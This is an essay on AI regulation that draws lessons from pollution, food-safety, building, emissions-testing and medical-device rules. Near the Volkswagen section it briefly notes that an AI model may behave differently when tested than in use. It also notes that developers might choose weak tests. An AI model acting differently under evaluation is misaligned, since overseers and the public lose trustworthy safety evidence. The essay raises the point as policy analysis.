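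Their numerical example shows what goes wrong if a rule punishes only inaction. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator will make the firm carry out any measure that would benefit the public, and there is also a 10% chance of discovering one that costs the firm $2 million. The expected payoff becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

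If an AI developer must withhold any model it finds to be dangerous, it has an incentive to choose easier tests, because the most informative test is the one most likely to keep its product off the market. A penalty for ignoring test results therefore needs to come with a penalty for inadequate testing, and with an inspector who can tell whether the testing was adequate. California's SB 53 covers both testing and acting on the results, since it requires a developer to write a framework and follow it, but the developer decides how thorough the planned tests will be.

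### Evidence from factories and meat plants

The best evidence on process rules comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required manufacturers to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan ways to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 plants over time, comparing those in states with these laws to those elsewhere. Plants subject to the laws made larger cuts in the total pounds of chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Because the study followed plants over time, the result can't be explained by some states having always been cleaner, but the states that passed these laws may have been changing in other ways too.

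Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* also found that facilities owned by S&P 500 companies did more pollution prevention under mandatory planning between 1991 and 2001. Both studies rely on plants' own reports of their releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that regulators' monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well the regulators can verify them.

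Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals suggests that planning rules can work, but also that their effects are hard to measure. The law requires firms to make a plan but not to carry it out. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) recounts how industry negotiated it with an environmental group in the late 1980s to avoid outright bans on chemicals. Even without a requirement to act, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state credits the law with part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But other New England states, which had no comparable law, also cut their toxic emissions by more than the national average.

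Massachusetts could rely on voluntary action because using less of a chemical often saves money. A developer that refuses more questions about biology usually saves no money, and it may lose customers who had legitimate reasons to ask. The pollution research is therefore stronger evidence for requiring developers to plan than for leaving them free to ignore their plans.

Food safety is closer to the AI case, because neither the danger nor the quality of a firm's precautions is easy to see. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A plant must list the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where it can control them and set a limit for each point. It must then monitor those limits,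 correct any failures and keep records.

Coglianese and Lazer report mixed results. After the rules took effect, *Salmonella* became between about 10% and 60% less common in meat and poultry, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven bacteria the government tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, and the 1996 rules also set limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so the planning may not have caused all of the decline.

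Many meat plants were complying badly. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, including incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Every plant had inspectors throughout, but they could check only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all their plants' plans could take up to five more years. A government could make the same mistake with AI by hiring people who can confirm that a developer followed its framework but can't recognise a poor framework.

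Management systems can also improve paperwork more than outcomes. Coglianese and Nash cite a study of British facilities in which those with an environmental management system had better record-keeping and training than similar facilities without one, but no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Most of the studies they review are more favourable, but in most of those the firms had adopted their systems voluntarily or at a customer's request, and may have been better managed to begin with.

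### New Zealand's leaking houses

Researchers have studied outcome rules less. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked experts around the world for any systematic study comparing outcome rules with other types, and found none. Fifteen years later, the National Academies still considered such research lacking. The best-known account of an outcome rule failing is a case study from New Zealand.

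In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building requirements with a code that stated how buildings should perform. Walls had to keep out moisture adequately, for example, but builders could choose how. The government published methods it would accept automatically, and a builder could use something else if the local council or a private certifier approved it. Many builders put up houses with flat, sealed cladding, little roof overhang and timber not treated against rot. Water got behind the cladding, couldn't drain away, and rotted the frames of thousands of homes.

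*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), by the political scientist Peter May, attributes the failure of New Zealand's building code largely to weak accountability. The code stated a reasonable goal, but nobody reliably checked that new methods would meet it, and the damage took years to appear, by which time buyers owned the rotting houses. New Zealand tightened the system with a new Building Act in 2004.

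In May's diagnosis, certifiers approved new methods on weak evidence and bore too little of the cost when they were wrong. This doesn't imply that builders should have had only one way to build a wall. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, similarly advises officials to examine how they will enforce an outcome rule before assuming that it will outperform the alternatives. An open-ended duty to make AI models "safe" would have the same weakness as New Zealand's code if the person who approved a novel safeguard could not test it and lost nothing by approving it.

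### Do outcome rules favour entrants?

People who worry about large firms writing the rules often recommend outcome requirements, because an entrant can then comply by its own method. They are usually right when the outcome is precise and anyone can take the test. Under the component-outcome clause, for example, a developer can pass by filtering its training data instead of building a classifier, and nobody needs to approve the filtering.

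A vague outcome requirement can lead every firm to use the leading firm's method, even if no official requires it. Suppose a law requires "adequate protection against biological misuse". An entrant could build its own safeguard for $1 million, but would have to spend another $5 million on studies and lawyers to show that it was adequate. Copying the leader's safeguard, which the regulator has already accepted, would cost $4 million. The entrant therefore saves $2 million by copying, although its own safeguard is cheaper to build and may be just as good.

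Regulation research supports parts of this story. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe noted that outcome rules can impose excessive costs on small firms, which must find their own way to comply, and that some firms would rather be told what to do. Trade associations and standards bodies then publish codes of practice to help, and these sometimes become the detailed rules that the outcome rule was supposed to replace. But this evidence comes from workshop participants' experience and doesn't measure how often small firms copy a market leader. The costs in the example above are made up, and the conclusion reverses if proving adequacy costs less than $3 million. A regulator can therefore help entrants by making adequacy cheaper to prove, for example by running tests itself or publishing the evidence it accepted from others.

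Process rules do not reliably favour entrants either. They cost more for a firm that has to create a compliance department than for one that already has one. A rule that names a method can suit a small firm with ordinary technology, so entrants with unusual technology have the most to gain from a rule that sets a measurable outcome.

### The case for process rules in AI

Coglianese and Lazer would choose among types of rule based on how much it costs the government to measure the result and how similar the firms are. If measurement costs little, an outcome rule lets each firm find the least expensive way to comply. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good method and require it. When neither condition holds, a process rule may be the best choice available, if the government can check firms' plans and make firms carry them out.

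Frontier AI seems to fail both conditions. The harm that matters most is rare and catastrophic, so officials have to predict it instead of counting cases. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its firms are similar and its technology is stable over time. The leading developers train broadly similar models, but their methods change within months.

Coglianese has since applied this reasoning to AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), he and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They prefer process rules, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end. But however many plans a developer files, these rules restrain it only if the regulator can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

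*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles for safe development, closely supervise how developers apply them and urgently build up expertise, then probably move towards more specific rules as understanding improves. One reason it gives is that developers are currently best placed to invent safety practices. That is plausible, but the approach creates a risk for newcomers. A regulator that learns what good practice looks like by supervising today's leading developers could easily write specific rules that describe what those developers do. To avoid this, the regulator would need evidence from other sources, including firms that had tried different safeguards, before setting those rules.

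Under the FRONTIER Act, a proposed bill, licensed outside bodies called independent verification organisations would judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Other large developers would need an auditor to certify only that they followed their own frameworks. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the auditor's check to seeing whether an essay answers the question, and the verification organisation's to judging its arguments. The auditor's check is a process rule, while the verification organisation's adds a whole-outcome test, because a very large developer can follow its framework perfectly and still fail.

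King mainly argues that the bill keeps today's technical standards out of the statute and leaves technical judgements to experts who can adapt. He also expects verifiers to compete on quality, because no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and the government could withdraw the licence of one that did shoddy work. Competition could also lower quality, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared. Coglianese and Lazer expect certifiers whom firms choose and pay to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. So the threat of losing a licence has to be credible, which again requires officials who can recognise poor work.

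Few companies train frontier AI models, so a competent agency could examine each one's safety plan before a release. By contrast, two federal process rules on chemical safety cover more than 25,000 and more than 15,000 facilities, so officials could not read every plan before it took effect. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, but the American FDA, which has fewer resources, checks them only afterwards. For frontier AI, developers' superior knowledge is therefore a better reason to let them plan for themselves than a shortage of inspectors is.

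A law can use different types of rule for different parts of the risk. Developers' computer systems resemble one another more than their safeguards do, so a rule on protecting model weights could be fairly specific, while a rule on misuse could let developers choose their methods. A process rule could also include a few measurable limits, as the food rules did.

Regulators who set measured limits need to consider whose conduct they are measuring. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Agriculture Department had exceeded its authority with its *Salmonella* limits, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A small developer that adapts another firm's open-weight model could face the same problem. If the adapted model fails a test of biological knowledge, that knowledge may already have been in the original model, so the rule has to specify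 which firm must act.

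## What does environmental regulation show about limits based on the best performer?

Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets numerical limits on toxic air pollution based on what the best plants in an industry emit. Other plants may meet the limit in any way they like, so they don't have to copy the best plants' equipment.

Congress adopted this approach in 1990 because an earlier one had produced few standards. The EPA was supposed to work out which limits would protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) reports that the agency issued standards for only seven substances in two decades. The 1990 amendments listed well over 100 pollutants and told the agency to start from what the best plants had already achieved, which is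 much easier to establish than a safe level of exposure.

### How the best plants' results become a limit

The EPA first divides polluters into categories, and it may set different limits for different types and sizes of plant within a category. For each category it must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking into account cost, energy use and other environmental effects. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, also sets a minimum strictness for each limit, which lawyers call the floor:

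- For existing plants in a category of 30 or more, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the plants for which the EPA has data.
- For existing plants in a smaller category, it must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best five.
- For a new plant, it must be at least as strict as what the "best controlled similar source" achieves in practice.

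The floor depends on what plants have achieved, whatever it cost them. The EPA considers cost only when it decides whether to go further.

In an invented category of 50 plants that emit a toxic metal, the best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams per ton of product. Their average is 4 grams, so the limit for existing plants can't be looser than 4. The limit for new plants can't be looser than 2, the best plant's rate. A plant that now emits 20 grams has to cut its emissions by 80%, but it can fit a filter, buy cleaner raw materials or seal its process. Two of the six best plants, those emitting 5 and 6 grams, also have to improve. If the category had only 20 plants, with the same ones at the top, the EPA would average the best five and get 3.6 grams.

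Such a limit requires the leaders' results without requiring their methods, but this makes little difference if only one method can produce those results. In the example, the plant that emits 2 grams may use a patented filter that nothing else can match. Every new plant would then have to buy that filter, and the patent's owner could charge a high price because the statute forbids the EPA to compromise patents or trade secrets. Limits on several pollutants can also conflict. The plants that emit the least mercury may not emit the least lead, so if the EPA calculates each floor separately, perhaps no existing plant meets both limits.

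A floor based on current performance may also be too weak. If every plant in an industry is dirty, the best 12% will be dirty too. Section 112 therefore has a second stage based on residual risk. Within eight years of setting a limit, the EPA must set a stricter one if public health requires it. For substances that may cause cancer, it must act if the person most exposed to a plant's emissions still has an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. This test does not depend on how well the best plants perform. The EPA must also review every limit at least every eight years to take account of better practices and technology.

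### When the EPA may require a method

Some pollution, such as leaks from hundreds of valves, never passes through a chimney where it can be measured. Section 112 lets the EPA control it by requiring a particular design, piece of equipment or working practice. The agency must first decide that an emission limit isn't feasible, either because the pollutant can't be channelled to one place or because measuring it isn't practicable. Whenever a numerical limit is feasible, the EPA must use one.

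Even when the EPA prescribes a method, a plant doesn't have to use it. If the plant's owner satisfies the agency, after public notice and comment, that another method will reduce emissions at least as much, the agency "shall permit" it. Officials can't refuse the alternative because they prefer the usual method. This test is easier to meet than the one in the recital in the EU's code of practice for AI, which also requires an alternative to be more efficient.

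An owner who wants to use an alternative to the prescribed equipment has to prove that it reduces emissions as much. Under an EPA rule reproduced by J. J. Keller, the applicant must collect and verify test data, which the EPA compares with data for the prescribed equipment. The agency can also set operation and maintenance conditions so that the reduction lasts. A small company at least knows what it has to prove, because the prescribed equipment's results give it a figure to match.

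The statute also reduces what an industry can gain by delaying the EPA's general rule. If the EPA is 18 months late in setting a limit for an industry, each large plant must apply for a permit with its own limit, which has to be equivalent to the one the EPA should have set.

### Did power stations use their freedom?

Coal-fired power stations provide some of the best evidence on whether numerical limits leave firms a real choice of method. A station can reduce its sulphur dioxide emissions by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust, or by burning lower-sulphur coal. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) report in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that stations built between 1971 and September 1977 could use either method to meet a limit of 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat, and that the rules for stations built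 later effectively required scrubbers.

The later rules were also numerical, but they required a percentage cut in the emissions the coal would otherwise have produced. A power station therefore got little credit for starting with cleaner coal. Similarly, a rule that AI developers must block 95% of dangerous requests would give no credit for removing dangerous material from the training data.

Older stations had much more choice under the Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995 and covered almost all coal-fired generating units from 2000. Each unit received permits to emit sulphur dioxide, based on its past fuel use, and could buy, sell or save them. Chan and colleagues studied 761 older units in 2002 and found that only 80, or 11%, had scrubbers. Another 28% burned only low-sulphur coal from two western basins. The rest blended different coals, used saved permits or bought more. Half of the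 scrubbers dated from before 1988, so the program can't have been the reason for those.

Chan and colleagues' price estimates help explain these choices. In the Northeast, low-sulphur coal from the Powder River basin cost about 23 cents more per million Btu than high-sulphur Appalachian coal and contained about 87% less sulphur. A scrubber, which they assume removes 85% of the sulphur dioxide, cost about 101 cents per million Btu. Switching coal could therefore achieve a similar reduction for about a quarter of the price, although some stations also had to alter their boilers. In the Midwest, the low-sulphur coal was the cheapest available.

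Permit trading saved less than economists had forecast. Chan and colleagues estimate that in 2002 the program cost these units $200 million less than a uniform limit with the same total emissions would have. Cropper, Carlson and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, had forecast long-run savings of $784 million a year, and Ellerman and colleagues had forecast $1.92 billion. The $200 million estimate probably understates what trading would eventually have saved, because in 2002 the units were still emitting 40% more than their permits for that year allowed, partly by using permits saved from earlier years.

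Stations could choose their own method in both cases, so the $200 million measures the benefit of trading, not of avoiding compulsory scrubbers. Burtraw (1996), in *Cost Savings Sans Allowance Trades?*, found that compliance in the early years cost much less than expected even though firms had traded relatively few permits. This suggests that the freedom to choose a method saved a good deal of money by itself.

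Trading also moved pollution to places where each ton harmed more people, because stations in the thinly populated West sold permits to stations in the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage across the whole program in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than it would have been without trading. The law capped total emissions, which were the same either way, so a regulator who looked only at that total would have missed the extra damage.

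### Stricter rules for new plants

Section 112 holds a new plant to the best plant's result, but holds existing plants only to an average and gives them up to three years to comply. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives some respectable reasons for treating new plants more strictly. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules after a firm has built its plant can seem unfair. He also gives a political reason, which is that existing firms, unlike future ones, can lobby, and a rule that costs newcomers more protects existing firms' profits, as Stigler argued about regulation in general.

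Rules that are stricter for new plants can keep old ones running longer. Stavins cites research by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that environmental regulation raised the age of power stations by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Becker and Henderson, who studied several industries between 1963 and 1992, found that stricter rules for new plants significantly reduced the number that firms opened. In organic chemicals, exempting old plants kept otherwise unprofitable ones in business.

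Stricter limits on new products can even increase pollution for a time. According to Gruenspecht's estimates, which Stavins also reports, America's 1981 limits for new cars reduced sales by between 2% and 5% over five years. Because people kept their older, dirtier cars, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the limits, though by 1990 they were 4.5% lower. Such an increase could last longer with power stations, because they can run for decades, while cars wear out fairly quickly.

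The clearest evidence on entry comes from the cement industry. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) models how American cement firms decided whether to enter, expand or leave before and after the 1990 amendments. Ryan estimates that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. Firms entered local markets 15 times in the decade before the amendments and four times in the years after. In his simulation of a typical market with two established firms, the larger firm's long-run profits rise by about $33 million, or 6%, and buyers pay 1.4% more for cement.

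Emission limits can't explain the change, because the EPA took 12 years to issue final limits for the new pollutants. Ryan attributes it to the certification and testing that the amendments required of brand-new plants. But something else may also have discouraged entry after 1990, because industry sources put the cost of this work at only $5 million to $10 million per plant, far less than the roughly $40 million rise he estimates. His figures leave out the benefits of cleaner air. Still, the study suggests that paperwork can protect incumbents before a rule has made anything safer, and that an estimate of compliance costs won't reveal this effect.

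### DuPont and the ozone layer

By the mid-1970s, the chemical company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but campaigned against restrictions in the meantime. According to a trade magazine quoted in *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace case study, the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

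In 1986, DuPont stopped opposing international limits on CFCs and began to support them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that its commercial interests had changed along with the science. After the United States restricted CFCs in aerosols, producers had too much capacity, and prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but they would cost five to ten times as much, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were on sale. A legal limit would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont expected its research to give it an advantage.

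The scientific evidence had also become stronger. British scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont's own researchers concluded in 1986 that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. DuPont also had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States. According to *Clean Air Warrior*, an account by the campaign group NRDC, a lawsuit had forced the EPA to agree to make a decision on CFCs, and a rule without a treaty would have put American producers at a disadvantage.

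DuPont's interests matched the public's on whether to limit CFCs, but not on how fast. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

They diverged further over what should replace the older chemicals. In 2017 executives of Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, met the head of the EPA to discuss the company's new coolants. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours wanted the agency to help promote them and hold off more environmentally friendly options. The Montreal Protocol restricted the harmful chemicals without requiring anyone to buy DuPont's substitutes, so a rival with a better coolant could still compete. A government can welcome a leading firm's support for a limit without letting the firm choose how others meet it.

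### Volkswagen and the emissions test

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The engines ran cleanly during the test, then switched to a mode that performed better. On the road, they emitted more than 40 times the legal limit. The law already expressly forbade such "defeat devices", according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

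Volkswagen could have met American emissions limits without cheating. AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* describes two practical technologies for removing nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue. One needs a tank of urea solution and a pump, and the other burns extra fuel and reduces the car's performance. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* reports that some of the company's engines could not meet the limits without losing performance. A limit based on the best performers puts the most pressure on firms whose technology lags, so those firms also have the most to gain from cheating.

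Regulators had already seen this kind of cheating in the 1990s, when, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the leading makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass the EPA's test but pollute more on long journeys. The trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million. Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance rule works only as well as its test, and that regulators have to keep looking for evasion. AI developers face a similar temptation, and a model may also behave differently when tested even if nobody programmed it to.

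### What carries over to frontier AI

An AI law could adopt section 112's order of preference. It would set a numerical limit where officials can measure the result, prescribe a method only where they can't, and accept any other method that works equally well. The EPA can usually set numerical limits because it can measure emissions, which monitors at power stations record continuously. No monitor can record the chance of an AI catastrophe, so much of frontier AI safety would need prescribed methods, and the right to use another method would matter more than it does for air pollution.

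The floor itself would work badly with so few developers. Suppose there are six, and their models give usable help on 1, 2, 10, 20, 30 and 60 out of every 1,000 dangerous test questions (these figures are invented). Under the rule for small categories, the floor for existing developers would be the average of the best five, or 12.6. That average includes all but one of the developers and is more than twelve times as lax as the leader's result. The floor for a newcomer would be 1, the result of a single firm. The leader could then tighten the newcomer's limit by improving its own score, which might make the public safer but would also let it raise its rivals' costs.

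Averages and trading also suit pollution better than catastrophic risk. If one power station emits a ton more and a similar one nearby emits a ton less, the total harm is about the same. A very safe AI model doesn't make up for a dangerous one, since a single model could cause a catastrophe. So every developer would have to meet the limit, and officials would have to base it on how much risk is tolerable instead of on what the leaders achieve. Section 112's second stage sets limits this way for cancer risk, but it relies on estimates of exposure and disease that have no good equivalent for AI.

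The timetable would also have to be much shorter, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly review fits better than section 112's eight-year one. The bill could also use something like the individual permits that take effect when the EPA misses a deadline, in case the Under Secretary is late in setting minimum requirements.

An AI law that is stricter on whatever is new also has to define "new". If it held new developers to a higher standard than established ones, it would repeat the bias that Stavins describes. If it applied the higher standard to every new model, incumbents would face it too, because they often replace their models. But exempting models already in use would still give developers a reason to keep selling older, less safe ones, much as drivers held on to their old cars.

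## What does medical regulation show about judging newcomers against established products?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most new medical devices onto the market if they are as safe and effective as a device already on sale. The maker chooses which device to match and doesn't have to choose the best one, whereas Section 112 of the Clean Air Act compares a new plant with the best in its industry.

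The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from a clinical trial, that the device itself is safe and effective. Most Class II devices, which fall in between, take a cheaper route called 510(k). *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms in which FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for premarket approval.

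### Substantial equivalence

To use the 510(k) route, a maker names a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two devices must have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology only if the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker shows with data that the device performs as well as the predicate.

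Suppose a company sells surgical staples and two newcomers want to compete with it. One has a slightly different staple, and can compare its strength with the original's in a laboratory. The other has a glue that sets under light. The glue raises questions about toxicity that staples did not, so its maker will probably need a harder regulatory route, even if wounds heal better with the glue. The rule therefore favours the firm whose product is more like the incumbent's, regardless of which product is safer.

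The evidence for the predicate may also be thin. When Congress created the system in 1976, it let devices already on sale stay on the market and serve as predicates, although the FDA had never reviewed most of them. A new device can rely on a predicate that relied on an earlier one, and so on back to 1976. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces one such family tree and examines the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predate the law, and the FDA's website has no information on their safety or efficacy. For another six, the legally required summaries are missing. The summaries for the last three mention bench tests but include neither the results nor any clinical data. The FDA may have seen evidence that it didn't publish, but outsiders can't check the original evidence behind hundreds of later meshes.

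Small differences can also add up along such a chain until the newest device has little in common with the oldest. Researchers call this predicate creep, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* names it as a cause of some well-known failures, including those of metal-on-metal hip implants.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that the 510(k) route could not reliably screen devices for safety because it mostly establishes their similarity to earlier devices. Its committee recommended replacing the route, though it did not claim that devices already on sale were dangerous. The FDA responded that it should keep the route and improve it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, objected that the committee wanted to replace a working system with one that nobody had specified or tried, and Congress kept the 510(k) route.

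### Recalls and inherited faults

Recall counts are weak support for the committee, because most devices take the 510(k) route and so most recalled devices will have taken it too. According to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death, and found that 80 had come through that route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97% of the recalled ones had 510(k) clearance. But the recall rate for devices with premarket approval was 2.7 times that for 510(k) devices, and for high-risk recalls it was 7.3 times as high. Clinical trials presumably didn't make those devices worse, and a faulty pacemaker is more dangerous than a faulty thermometer. Comparing the two routes therefore can't separate the quality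 of the review from the danger of the product.

Comparing 510(k) devices with one another avoids part of this problem. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, 11.4% of which had been recalled by the end of 2020. A device was 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled if its predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than if they had none. Only 0.8% of the devices had such predicates, and the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 2.8 to 15.8 points).

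*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) focuses on Class I recalls, the most serious kind. Under FDA rules, such a recall does not disqualify a device from serving as a predicate. The researchers identified the predicates of 127 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, and 56 of those devices had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices that later relied on recalled ones were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices that relied on matched predicates.

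Neither study proves that a new device inherited its predicate's fault. Two infusion pumps may fail in similar ways because pumps are hard to make. A recall can also result from a bad batch or a misprinted label rather than a design flaw. The maker of a repaired device may also have good reason to compare it with the faulty version. Still, a sixfold difference is large enough that a regulator should want to know why a predicate was recalled before accepting it.

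An industry expert interviewed by Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, called the two studies a "shot across the bow" for manufacturers. Later that year, the FDA proposed nonbinding guidance advising makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The agency had earlier looked into retiring older predicates, but a legal critic quoted by Jama Software, which sells software to device makers, objected that it had no mandate to do this on its own. The recall data are another reason for caution, since recalls in the sample of 35,176 devices were slightly less common when the newest predicate was older, perhaps because the faults of older devices have had time to appear. A predicate's safety record therefore seems a better reason to exclude it than its age.

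### The cost of going first

A novel device with no predicate used to fall into Class III automatically, even if it posed little danger. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for a "De Novo" classification into Class I or II instead. The maker must show that the general rules for devices, plus any "special controls" for that type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls can include particular tests, labels or monitoring after sale. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) describes special controls that address the risks of algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic interference for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera.

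The De Novo route gives a device with a different design a way to reach the market, because the FDA judges the device by its own risks. But once the agency grants the request, the new device can serve as a predicate for others. The first firm pays to establish what the evidence should be, and later firms can save money by making similar devices. By law, the standard fee alone is more than six times as high for a De Novo request as for a 510(k) submission.

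The best measurements of the disadvantage of going first come from Class III, the category for high-risk medical devices. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 such devices whose makers applied for premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to approve the first device of a type than to approve the first one submitted after that approval. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of such a delay at upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. For drugs, by contrast, earlier applicants had shorter reviews than later ones.

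Stern found that officials' unfamiliarity with a technology explained very little of the longer wait for the first device in a product category. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer designs into separate product categories. The first device in a new category still waited longer, even though officials already understood defibrillators. Across eight groups of heart devices, being first in a category added five to seven months to the wait, even after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had already approved similar technology.

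Much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what an application should contain. Drug-eluting stents are small tubes that hold an artery open and release medication. The FDA published its criteria for them only in 2008, after five makers had applied and four had succeeded. Average approval time then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. It also fell for the three other kinds of heart device for which the FDA published guidance. These are raw averages for only 64 devices, 15 of them approved under the new guidance, and reviewers may have become faster for other reasons. But they fit the rest of Stern's evidence and suggest that regulators can help entrants with little effort by publishing their criteria.

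Small firms were less likely to go first. In heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was between 25% and 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The delay may have deterred them, since a firm with little capital finds it harder to survive seven months without sales. They may also have lacked the money to develop something new. Going first did have a benefit, because a pioneer had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years. Stern could observe only devices that the FDA approved, so the figures exclude firms that gave up.

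Stern's study of the FDA's advisory committees found that members with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new device, mostly because they supported products made by competitors of the firms they had ties to. Stern's explanation is that a competitor's approval makes it easier for later products to be approved. Incumbents may therefore welcome a newcomer if its approval would help them get their own products approved later.

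### Criteria in place of a competitor's product

In 1976 Congress expected the FDA to write mandatory performance standards for Class II devices. By 1990 the agency had not issued any, and Congress let it use special controls instead. Each standard required a slow rulemaking, Class II contained hundreds of device types, and officials needed evidence about what level of performance was good enough. The agency also had little reason to hurry, because makers could sell their products through the 510(k) route in the meantime.

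In 1997 the FDA issued a standard for the wires that connect patients to monitors, after children were electrocuted when someone plugged the wires into a power source. The standard requires connectors that can't touch a live contact. It covers a single hazard, and an inspector can easily check compliance. A separate radiation law sets numerical limits for X-ray machines, which can be checked directly with instruments. For more complicated hazards, the agency mostly relied on comparing new devices with established ones.

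Since 1997 the FDA has also been able to recognise consensus standards written by private bodies. A maker can voluntarily declare that its device meets one as part of its evidence. This saves work for a newcomer whose device fits the standard, though established firms may have had more say in the committee that wrote it.

The Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which the FDA set up in 2019, goes further. The FDA publishes performance criteria and test methods for ten well-understood types of device, including surgical sutures, urinary catheters and soft contact lenses. A maker whose device meets the criteria doesn't have to test it against a competitor's. 24x7's *FDA takes steps to modernize 510(k) medical device program* quotes Jeffrey Shuren, then the head of the FDA's device centre, as saying that the maker of a spinal plate, for example, could skip the side-by-side comparison. This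 spares a small company from having to obtain and test a competitor's plates. The company also aims for a level of performance the FDA has chosen, regardless of how the predicate performs.

But the pathway helps newcomers less than its name suggests. FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* still requires a maker to name a predicate, and the new device must have the same indications for use and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The light-setting glue would fail that test even if it held a wound better than any staple. The FDA also invites industry to suggest criteria. Established firms have the most data to offer and could propose criteria their own products already meet. The pathway is at least optional, and the FDA guidance allows "an alternative approach" that satisfies the law.

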